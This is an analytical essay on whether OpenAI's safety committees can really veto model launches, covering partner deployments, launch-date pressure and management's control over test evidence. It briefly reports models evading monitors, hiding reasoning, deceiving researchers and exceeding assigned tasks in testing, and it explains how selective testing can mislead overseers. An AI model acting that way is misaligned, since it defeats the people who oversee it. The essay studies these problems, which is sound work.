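McCauley's discovery, OpenAI's advice against the test and Microsoft's eventual confirmation are known only from press reports. The confirmation is the strongest evidence of the three, because it went against Microsoft's interest and contradicted its earlier denial. It's therefore safe to conclude that Microsoft let people in India use GPT-4 before its public release. The DSB had probably not approved the test. The accounts from Kokotajlo, Campbell and The New Yorker agree on this, although they may share some sources. There is much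 less evidence about who at OpenAI knew what.

### Could the Deployment Safety Board have stopped it?

Microsoft described the DSB in an October 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to the paper, the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment" (Microsoft, 2023). Downstream deployment means putting the model into a product such as Bing.

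The India test would have counted on both grounds. According to Madhyamam, ordinary people in India were unknowingly using GPT-4 before those in any other country, and they reached the model through a downstream product. Calling it a "test" would have made no difference. But Microsoft wrote this description about a year after the test and said it expected the process to evolve. The companies may have used narrower wording in 2022, and may even have added "downstream deployment" because of what happened in India.

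The paper is also hard to reconcile with Shaw's later statement. Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed, but Shaw attributed an approval in early 2023 to a predecessor of the DSB. The predecessor may have been the same people working under another name. Either way, an approval in early 2023 came too late to cover a test in 2022.

A larger problem is that the paper describes a review, not a veto. Microsoft explained that staff prepare detailed records for the DSB and that it later runs a separate safety review of the finished product. It didn't explain how the DSB votes, what happens if the two companies' members disagree, or what one company can do if the other launches without approval. Microsoft had helped create the DSB, so it was subject to the DSB's review. But a joint review that no contract enforces works only as long as both companies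 choose to wait for it.

Several contract terms could have made the DSB's decision binding:

- a ban on giving anyone outside the two companies access to the model, even in a trial in one country, before the DSB approves in writing
- a rule that Microsoft may use an early copy only for internal testing until then
- a rule for tied votes, with refusal as the default
- a duty to tell both companies' directors promptly about any breach, so that a director doesn't have to hear of it by chance
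- a right for OpenAI to suspend Microsoft's access to the model, or to later ones, after a breach

The contract between the companies is secret, so it may have contained some of these terms. But OpenAI would have found the last one, a right to cut off its partner, difficult to use. It developed its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, so Microsoft did not depend on OpenAI to send it the model files. Microsoft also invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, so OpenAI needed Microsoft more than a typical supplier needs a customer and could not risk losing it.

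### Four kinds of arrangement

The India test depended on one unusually close partnership. Developers now get their models to users through several kinds of arrangement, and a veto fails at a different point in each.

#### Cloud resale

A cloud company can sell access to another developer's model from its own data centres, under its own terms and safeguards. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, where it applies its own content filters. If a committee approves a model for ChatGPT because of protections built into ChatGPT, that approval is little evidence that the model is safe to sell through Azure.

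A partner's rules on who may use a model can also differ from the developer's. Ben's Bites' *OpenAI employees claim the DOD tested Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models* links to a Wired report that the US Defense Department experimented with the Azure version before January 2024, when OpenAI lifted its blanket ban on military use. The ban restricted who could use the models rather than whether they could be released, and it may never have applied to Azure's customers. But if a committee had approved a model on the understanding that armies couldn't use it, that understanding would have been wrong.

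Resale is the easiest of the four to bring under a veto. The developer usually supplies each new model separately, so the committee can limit its approval to specific sales channels and require the reseller to keep equivalent safeguards.

#### Licences to a model's weights

A licence can give a partner more independence, particularly if the partner holds the weights and can modify the model. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These rights cover models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, with suitable safety guardrails. The announcement left open who decides whether the guardrails are suitable.

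The date of delivery matters most. Suppose a licensee receives each model when training ends, and the SSC refuses to release one three months later. OpenAI can't launch it, but the licensee has had it for three months and may have a product ready. If the licence covers only models the SSC has already approved, the refusal stops both companies. Early delivery has happened before, as Microsoft worked with GPT-4 for months before its release, and there was a good reason for it, since engineers need time to build and test a product. A licence can allow this work but forbid the partner to let outsiders use the result.

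#### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can become a licensee. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. If the SSC had changed its mind a month later, it could have stopped OpenAI from offering the models, but it could not have deleted the copies other people had downloaded.

Safeguards also don't always come with a model's weights. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft said it had turned on its content filters by default for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own platform. Someone running the same model on their own computers would have had to add filters themselves, and a person planning to misuse it would not add them.

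A committee therefore has to judge an open-weight model by what outsiders could modify it to do. OpenAI partly did this before releasing the gpt-oss models, by fine-tuning the larger one for dangerous tasks to see how far an attacker could get. The committee also needs to know whether any partner has the right to publish weights.

#### Joint ventures

In a joint venture, two companies own a third. For example, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank each own half of SB OAI Japan, which sells AI services to businesses in Japan. There is no sign that either company has used the venture to avoid a safety review, and a local sales company is a normal way to enter a market.

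The venture is still a separate company, and its board does not have to follow a resolution passed by OpenAI's board. If it only resells what OpenAI supplies, its position is much like a cloud reseller's. A venture that has its own copy of the weights, or trains its own models, could launch a model that OpenAI's committee had never seen. Banks once used off-balance-sheet companies similarly, to keep risks outside rules that applied to the parent bank.

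### What "controlled affiliates" leaves out

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general addresses some of these problems. According to the text quoted in Not For Private Gain, the SSC oversees the safety and security practices of "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates with respect to model development and deployment", so management can't avoid the committee's oversight by launching a model through a wholly owned subsidiary.

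Control usually means holding most of the votes in a company or having some other power to direct it. If OpenAI owns 30% of a venture and a partner owns the rest, the venture is not a controlled affiliate, even if all its products depend on OpenAI's models. If the two split the votes equally, OpenAI can block the venture's decisions but may not be able to direct them. Whether that counts as control depends on a definition that OpenAI has not published.

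The wording also covers only companies controlled by the Corporation, OpenAI's for-profit arm. It therefore excludes Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI but isn't controlled by it. It would also exclude a second company that the nonprofit set up directly, alongside the Corporation. The nonprofit would control that company and could extend the SSC's remit to it, but the extension wouldn't be automatic.

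The SSC could narrow this gap by treating the supply of a model as an action of the Corporation. OpenAI itself decides whether to send weights to a minority venture, and that decision plausibly concerns "deployment". The SSC could then refuse the transfer, although it has no authority over the venture. It can no longer keep a model from the venture once the venture has the weights, or the staff and computers to train its own.

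#### OpenAI's Irish company

In the European Union, an Irish subsidiary is responsible for OpenAI's compliance. It should count as a controlled affiliate, so the SSC's oversight should extend to it. But legal responsibility for a model doesn't give the Irish company the practical power to stop its release. Staff in the United States train and test the models, and the SSC belongs to an American nonprofit. The Irish company's directors could refuse to offer a model that might expose the company to a fine, but a parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors.

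The arrangement gives European regulators a company they can question and penalise, which is useful after a bad launch. But it doesn't require the SSC to consult them, or require anyone to tell the SSC when regulators raise a concern.

A partner's launch in Europe might fall outside OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI describes as covering models "that OpenAI has deployed externally". On a literal reading, this excludes a model that Microsoft deploys under licence before OpenAI does. OpenAI does promise to consider a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, which should include distribution through partners, but that promise covers OpenAI's own plans and not those a partner makes independently.

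### Moving the work to another company

A developer's management could go further and transfer the researchers, data and contracts for computing power to a new company, where the veto would not apply. There is no documented case of an AI developer moving a training run or a team to another company to escape a safety veto.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow, and staff threatened to leave. This is the nearest example of staff moving to a partner to get around a veto. However, the directors had used their power over the chief executive, not a veto over a model, and the staff wanted Altman back more than they wanted to release anything in particular. The threat was enough to reverse the board's decision, so the mass move wasn't needed. The threat was believable partly because Microsoft already had the computers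 and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

A committee could not veto resignations, because California law largely bars employers from stopping their staff from joining a rival. It could have a veto over transferring what the company owns, such as weights, training code and reserved computing power. A new company would then have to rebuild from what its staff remember, unless a partner already has a licensed copy.

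## Launch dates and commitments that raise the cost of a veto

A contract with a partner can weaken a veto. If a developer has promised a partner a new model by 1 March and its safety committee refuses the model in February, the developer has to break its promise. A public launch date has a similar effect, because customers plan around it and investors want an explanation if the company misses it. The committee can still refuse, but each promise management makes adds to the harm a refusal would do to the company.

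### The cost of saying no

Suppose a committee blocks a launch whenever the harm it expects to prevent, *p* × *H*, is greater than the cost of delay, *C*. Here *p* is the probability of a serious harm and *H* is its size.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If a delay would cost $40 million, a safety committee that compares the two figures blocks the launch. But if management announces a date and signs contracts with partners before the committee meets, and this adds $90 million to the cost of delay, the total rises to $130 million. The committee then approves the launch, although the risk is still 2%.

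The committee approves any model whose probability of serious harm is below *C*/*H*, and the contracts have loosened its standard by raising that threshold from 0.8% to 2.6%. If the committee had voted before the contracts were signed, it would have refused the model, and the refusal would not have broken any contracts.

The example assumes that a delay would remove all of the risk. If more work on the model would only halve the risk, a delay would prevent $50 million of expected harm, and commitments worth slightly more than $10 million would be enough to reverse the decision.

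In *The Downside of Deadlines*, Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) reach a similar result with a more realistic model of a government regulator. The regulator learns about a product gradually, from noisy evidence of its quality and from occasional harmful events, and approves it once the evidence is good enough that waiting for more isn't worthwhile. If the regulator gets a bonus for meeting a deadline, it wrongly approves more products. The error rate rises with the size of the bonus, sometimes exponentially, so whoever sets the deadline may not be able to predict how much damage the deadline will do.

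This is a borderline case of circumvention, because the committee does vote and may have all the facts. But management had already settled much of the question by signing contracts that the committee had no say in.

### How far a duty to the mission helps

On safety matters, OpenAI's directors, like the SSC, must consider only the mission, so they are not supposed to make this trade. They should leave out lost profits and contract penalties. If the $130 million is all losses of this kind, the cost of delay falls to zero and the committee blocks the launch.

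The duty is less help when a delay would hurt other people. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so if hospitals have arranged to use a new model, a director can properly count the harm a delay may do to patients. A director may also believe that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival, or cost OpenAI money that it would have spent on safety research. Directors can use arguments like these to count the $90 million again without anyone mentioning stockholders.

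The duty also applies only to safety and security decisions, so management might treat a contract with a delivery date as an ordinary commercial matter, even though it will affect a later safety vote. Not For Private Gain also raises a concern about divided loyalties. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and two who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. There is no public evidence that these ties have changed a safety vote.

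More basically, loyalty to the mission can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose the launch date leaves one week for tests that need two months, and the shortened tests miss a problem. The committee estimates the risk at 0.5% instead of 2%, which puts the expected harm at $25 million instead of $100 million. If a delay would cost the public $40 million, even a committee that cares only about the mission will approve the launch.

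### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after about a week of testing for catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, citing The Washington Post, reports that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed up a new set of tests to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. "We basically failed at the process," an anonymous source told the Post. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

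OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said it had completed them all on a compressed schedule. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, the same person said OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

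Both sides may be right, because a team can finish every test on its list in a week and still have no time to repeat a test or investigate an odd result. Neither article identifies a danger that longer testing would have caught.

OpenAI could easily have cancelled the party, so the invitations did little to make a delay harder. They are better evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected the tests to change nothing. However, the company did postpone the model's voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way.

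The pressure in this case fell on the testers. OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that same month, and only as an advisory panel. The episode therefore shows how a launch date can reduce the evidence testers gather, but not how a committee with a veto would have responded.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug regulation provides better data on deadlines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA must decide 90% of applications on time or risk losing money. The time limit for most drugs was 12 months at first and has been 10 since 1997. For priority drugs, it is six months.

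In a March 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and his colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before one of these deadlines with drugs it approved earlier or later. Approval was 3.4 times as likely in those two months as at any other time, CTV News reported. The drugs approved in those months also had a rate of later withdrawals or serious safety warnings four to five times higher than the others. They included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

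#### The FDA's objections

The FDA immediately disputed the study. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who headed its drug division, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Another official pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

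In July 2008 Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five serious warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, which cover 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs the FDA approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

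Those percentages imply the odds ratio (the odds of a problem in one group divided by the odds in the other) fell from about 5.3 to about 3.4. The corrected comparison depends on roughly 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so reclassifying a few drugs could change it considerably. The two sides also seem to have sorted approvals differently, since 88 of 314 drugs is far from a vast majority.

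#### Later studies

Using a larger sample, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found strong evidence in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, the chance of approval was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and it dropped sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals bunched around the new date.

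The 2012 study also examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

The second finding is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, controlled for other plausible causes, and found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, was defending his agency's record, but his objection that difficult drugs might explain the result is reasonable. Reviewers can approve an easy case early, while a drug with worrying data is more likely to still be under review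 near the deadline and to cause safety problems later. However, the 2008 study found that drugs that missed their deadlines had fewer problems than those that just met them, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), found a smaller effect. It followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety problems of the other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so fast review is not dangerous in itself. Deadlines clearly change the timing of approvals and probably also lead to some worse decisions, though the effect on decisions is likely smaller than the first study suggested.

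A date may affect safety decisions even when missing it carries no penalty. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more harmful effects, including deaths. In a summary of the work (2021), they report that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea fell in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

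The FDA can meet a drug review deadline by rejecting the drug, but a company can meet a launch date only if its committee approves, so a launch date creates more pressure to approve. However, the FDA risked losing part of its budget if it was late, and members of the SSC face no comparable penalty.

### Launches that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI has dropped planned dates several times. On 12 July 2025, just days before the company planned to release an open-weight model, Altman wrote that it needed more time for safety tests and did not know how long they would take. This was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) described the postponement as indefinite, but it lasted only weeks, and OpenAI published the weights in August.

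Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested a delay twice, that requests for data had caused many other delays, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant with its promise that the SSC can halt releases.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee can slow a launch. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether OpenAI had promised them to anyone. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays caused little disruption. A request for data is also easier to make than a refusal, because it doesn't commit the committee to anything and it gives management something to do. A request that arrives late enough delays a launch much as a short veto would.

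#### GPT-6 Astra

The delay to GPT-6 Astra came after Kolter testified, so it was not one of those he described. It lasted less than four weeks:

- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.
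- **1 September:** OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

OpenAI seems to have had few promises to break when it slowed the release of its Astra model, since the timing had been unclear even before the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI said during the pause that it would eventually release the model. That is a small commitment in itself, because it commits the company to a launch, though not to a date.

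The safeguards OpenAI described on 1 September were much stronger than those of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI did not publish figures for Astra before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

OpenAI acknowledged on launch day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol through its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI took the trend seriously but launched anyway, pointing out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A committee could reasonably have accepted that argument or asked to delay the launch by a month.

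#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

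This is stronger evidence than a delay, because OpenAI gave up the launch of a finished product. Under the cost-of-veto model, though, that decision may have been easier than it looks. The October date was an internal plan that became public through the Journal's report, so OpenAI had less to retract. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. And its own researchers had found the problems, which made the risk hard to dismiss.

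#### Who made the decisions

Public evidence attributes only the delays Kolter described to the SSC, some linked to formal requests and others to requests for data. The delay of the open-weight model, which Altman announced, could be one of these, but no public evidence connects it to the committee. OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown as a company decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plans, which suggests that the government did not order the delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but she is an employee, and the news reports don't mention a committee vote.

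The SSC may have approved or even prompted all of these decisions, but the public evidence shows only that management restrained itself by changing its plans in the two Astra cases. These cases don't show what would happen if the SSC wanted to stop a launch that management had promised to customers and still wanted.

### Committee meetings and stock market listings

Ordinary scheduling can also give management an advantage, without any announcement. If a committee meets every three months, a model that is ready two weeks after a meeting must wait for the next one, or the members must decide by email without their usual discussion. If management brings the model to a meeting two days before the launch, the members can hardly ask for more tests without causing a visible delay.

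There is no documented case of an AI developer timing a launch around a safety committee's meetings. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since OpenAI does not publish when the SSC meets or receives test results. Finding a pattern would require those dates and a record of when management chose each launch date. Without them, outsiders can't use the two-day gap between a safety announcement and a release, as with GPT-6 Astra, to infer how much time the committee had to review the model.

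A stock market listing could make delays more expensive over a longer period. Before a listing, a company tells investors how it expects to grow, and its share price can fall if a flagship model is delayed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, was on track for what could be one of the largest listings in history. The duty to ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions exists for this situation, but it does not stop executives from giving investors a launch date.

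A planned share listing might also make managers more cautious, even if they care only about money, because a serious accident in the month before the sale could cost the company more than a late product. Whether this caution outweighs the pressure to launch on time probably depends on how likely managers think an accident is, and whether they expect it before or after the sale.

No public evidence links an AI launch to the timing of a stock market listing. OpenAI slowed one model and shelved another in 2026 while preparing to go public, which suggests the opposite, although the slowdown was short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who considered the pause a legitimate effort but expected market pressures to help determine how long such efforts last. A rule against announcing a launch date before the committee has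 voted would remove some of that pressure, though investors can form expectations without an announcement.

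## Who controls what the committee sees and when

A launch date can leave a safety committee too little time to learn about a model. Management also influences what the committee learns more directly, because management's own staff choose the tests, run them, write the reports and decide when to send them. A committee with a veto may therefore approve almost everything management proposes, even if nobody lies to it or disobeys it.

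### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal, such as a board, can overrule an agent, such as management, but each must work to learn which projects are good. If the principal learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent does, the principal accepts his proposal for fear of picking something worse, so he has real authority even though she still has the right to decide.

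Suppose a committee has the final say in every case. It knows enough to judge for itself in 20% of cases, and management knows enough to make a proposal in 90%. The committee then decides 20% of cases itself and approves management's proposal in another 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and no project goes ahead. If management's favourite project is worth, on average, 60% as much to the committee as the committee's own first choice, the committee gets about 63% of the value it would get if it were always well informed (0.2 + 0.72 × 0.6).

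Overload and urgency both give the agent more real authority. A principal who supervises many matters investigates each one less, and one who loses money by waiting investigates only briefly. Having several principals can produce the same effect, because each may leave the reading to the others. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who get involved only once the documents arrive and usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

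They also find that if the two sides' goals are far enough apart, an agent whom the principal can overrule does better by keeping information from her, since she might use it against his project. An agent with the right to decide doesn't have this reason to withhold information. Giving a committee a stronger veto could therefore make management less open with it, unless the committee also has a right to look at the evidence directly.

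The model assumes that the agent's favourite project benefits the principal on average, so approving it blindly is better than doing nothing. A safety committee may reasonably believe that blindly approving a powerful AI model is worse than doing nothing, and refuse anything it can't assess. Management then has to persuade the committee with evidence, and which evidence management chooses to show becomes important.

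### Persuasion by choice of test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one person can influence another's decision just by choosing which investigation to carry out, even if the first person has to report the result honestly and the second knows the reason for the choice. The paper's example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge, but the same numbers apply to a company and its safety committee.

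Suppose 30% of models are safe, and the committee approves any model it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe. It refuses every model if there is no test, and approves only the safe 30% if the test is perfect. Management can get more models approved by choosing a test that passes every safe model and 3 in 7 unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 300 safe ones and 300 unsafe ones pass. A model that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the committee approves all 600, knowing that half of them are unsafe.

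The test is worthless to the committee because it doesn't increase the number of correct decisions. If the committee had refused all 1,000 models, it would have been right about the 700 unsafe ones. With the test, it correctly approves the 300 safe models and refuses 400 of the unsafe ones, which is also 700 correct decisions.

Now suppose the committee wants to be 90% sure that a model it approves is safe. If the test still passes every safe model, it can pass only 1 in 21 unsafe models, and the share of models approved falls to a third.

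| | Unsafe models that pass | Approved, out of 1,000 | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No test** | – | 0 | 0 |
| **Management's test, 50% bar** | 3 in 7 | 600 | 300 |
| **Management's test, 90% bar** | 1 in 21 | 333 | 33 |
| **Perfect test** | None | 300 | 0 |

If a share *s* of models is safe and the committee's bar *t* is higher than *s*, management can get a share *s*/*t* of all models approved. If *t* is lower than *s*, the committee approves without any test, so management does best by not running an informative one.

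A high bar limits the harm, but by its own standards the committee still gains nothing from the test. A 90% bar makes sense for a committee that considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. For that committee, 33 unsafe approvals cancel out the benefit of 300 safe ones. It gains only if the test is more informative than the one management would pick. The committee should therefore choose the tests itself, and also set a high bar in case management has more influence over them than the committee realises.

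No company can design a test this precisely, because it doesn't know in advance which unsafe models will pass. But it can make a test easier to pass, for example by giving a model only a few attempts at a dangerous task or by hiring amateurs to attack the model's safeguards. Staff who are short of time may do this without meaning to mislead anyone.

Selective reporting is worse. Suppose management has ten versions of a test that wrongly passes 1 in 21 unsafe models. Their errors are independent, and management shows the committee only the best result. An unsafe model then has about a 39% chance of passing. If 700 of 1,000 models are unsafe and every safe model passes, the committee approves about 570, believing that 90% of them are safe when 47% are unsafe. The committee can prevent this by agreeing on a list of tests beforehand and asking for every result.

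### What OpenAI's board and executives heard

In the persuasion example, the committee at least knows that a model exists and needs its approval. Former OpenAI directors and executives say that in 2022 and 2023 they could not rely on knowing even that much. Some of their accounts are better supported than others.

#### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of it from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another board member, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

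This is good evidence that management didn't tell the board, because it comes from two directors testifying under oath about events they witnessed. Neither was neutral, since Zilis works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Toner lost her seat after helping to dismiss Altman. But they aren't allied with each other, and their accounts agree.

It's unclear whether management broke a rule. No public document from the time required the board to approve a launch, and ChatGPT was similar to models that OpenAI already sold to developers. The board had general authority over the company but couldn't use it on a launch it hadn't heard about.

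Once a product is out, a board can only withdraw it. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who can step in only after a project has started will do so only if she expects to lose more from the project than from reversing it. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, so the loss from withdrawing it grew very quickly.

#### GPT-4's features

According to reporters who investigated Altman's dismissal, he told the directors before GPT-4's release that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved several of the model's features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that some of the features had not been approved. McCauley learned of the India test around the same time.

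The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from press accounts based largely on unnamed sources, and because OpenAI's lead counsel has rejected the allegations in one of them. If the account is right, a false report of an approval had the same effect as a real approval until a director asked to see the document.

#### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The best-documented case involves a claim that a review was unnecessary. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she understood this to be true, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that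 she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she then made sure the model went through the DSB, to be safe.

Reports conflict on what happened to the model. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Peters doesn't name the model Murati was talking about, but Molo's description of the false claim closely matches hers. If it was the same model, her testimony is the better evidence, because she described under oath something she had done herself, while Molo was putting his side's version of the facts to an expert witness. The model was therefore probably reviewed in the end.

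That expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. He said a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was commenting on facts he had been asked to assume.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, which might bias her against Altman, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and criticised the board for dismissing him. Her testimony is also consistent with Altman having misremembered or misread what Kwon told him. Either way, the DSB's review depended on an executive doubting what she had heard and checking it. A legal opinion that no review is needed can disable a veto before the veto-holder knows about the model, so the veto-holder should receive any such opinion directly from the lawyers.

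#### The replies and the verdict

Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor. Both replies are general, and neither gives another version of the conversation about the lawyers. Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

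One of those colleagues, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". After writing it, he changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, a reason that doesn't contradict the accusation.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late under a three-year time limit but did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

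### How much the SSC can find out

At least on paper, the SSC has better access to information than the directors had in 2022, but it still needs people with enough time and knowledge to decide what to ask for.

#### Staff

The committee's part-time members may have little help. A contract that OpenAI hasn't published requires the corporation to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources for free. By September 2026 the nonprofit had no chief executive. It had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but Not For Private Gain found no sign that it had hired anyone to oversee the corporation. The committee may use company staff or outside advisers without announcing it, so its members don't necessarily work alone.

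Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so this may not be his full view of the SSC. But "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt the corporation's releases.

The nonprofit can afford more help. Twenty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the $1 billion it said in March it would spend over the following year. The committee would do better to hire them itself than to borrow them from the corporation, since borrowed staff would have to return to working for the managers they had been checking.

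#### Directors on two boards

The overlap between the nonprofit's board and the corporation's should help the committee in one respect, because directors who attend both boards' meetings hear about products early. But the information still comes from management, usually along with the commercial case for the launch. Not For Private Gain includes a question about whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, which would matter if the corporation's lawyers again had to say whether a model needed review.

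The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were bankers (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They may be good at questioning a company's accounts, but they add little to the board's ability to question a test of whether a model can hide its reasoning.

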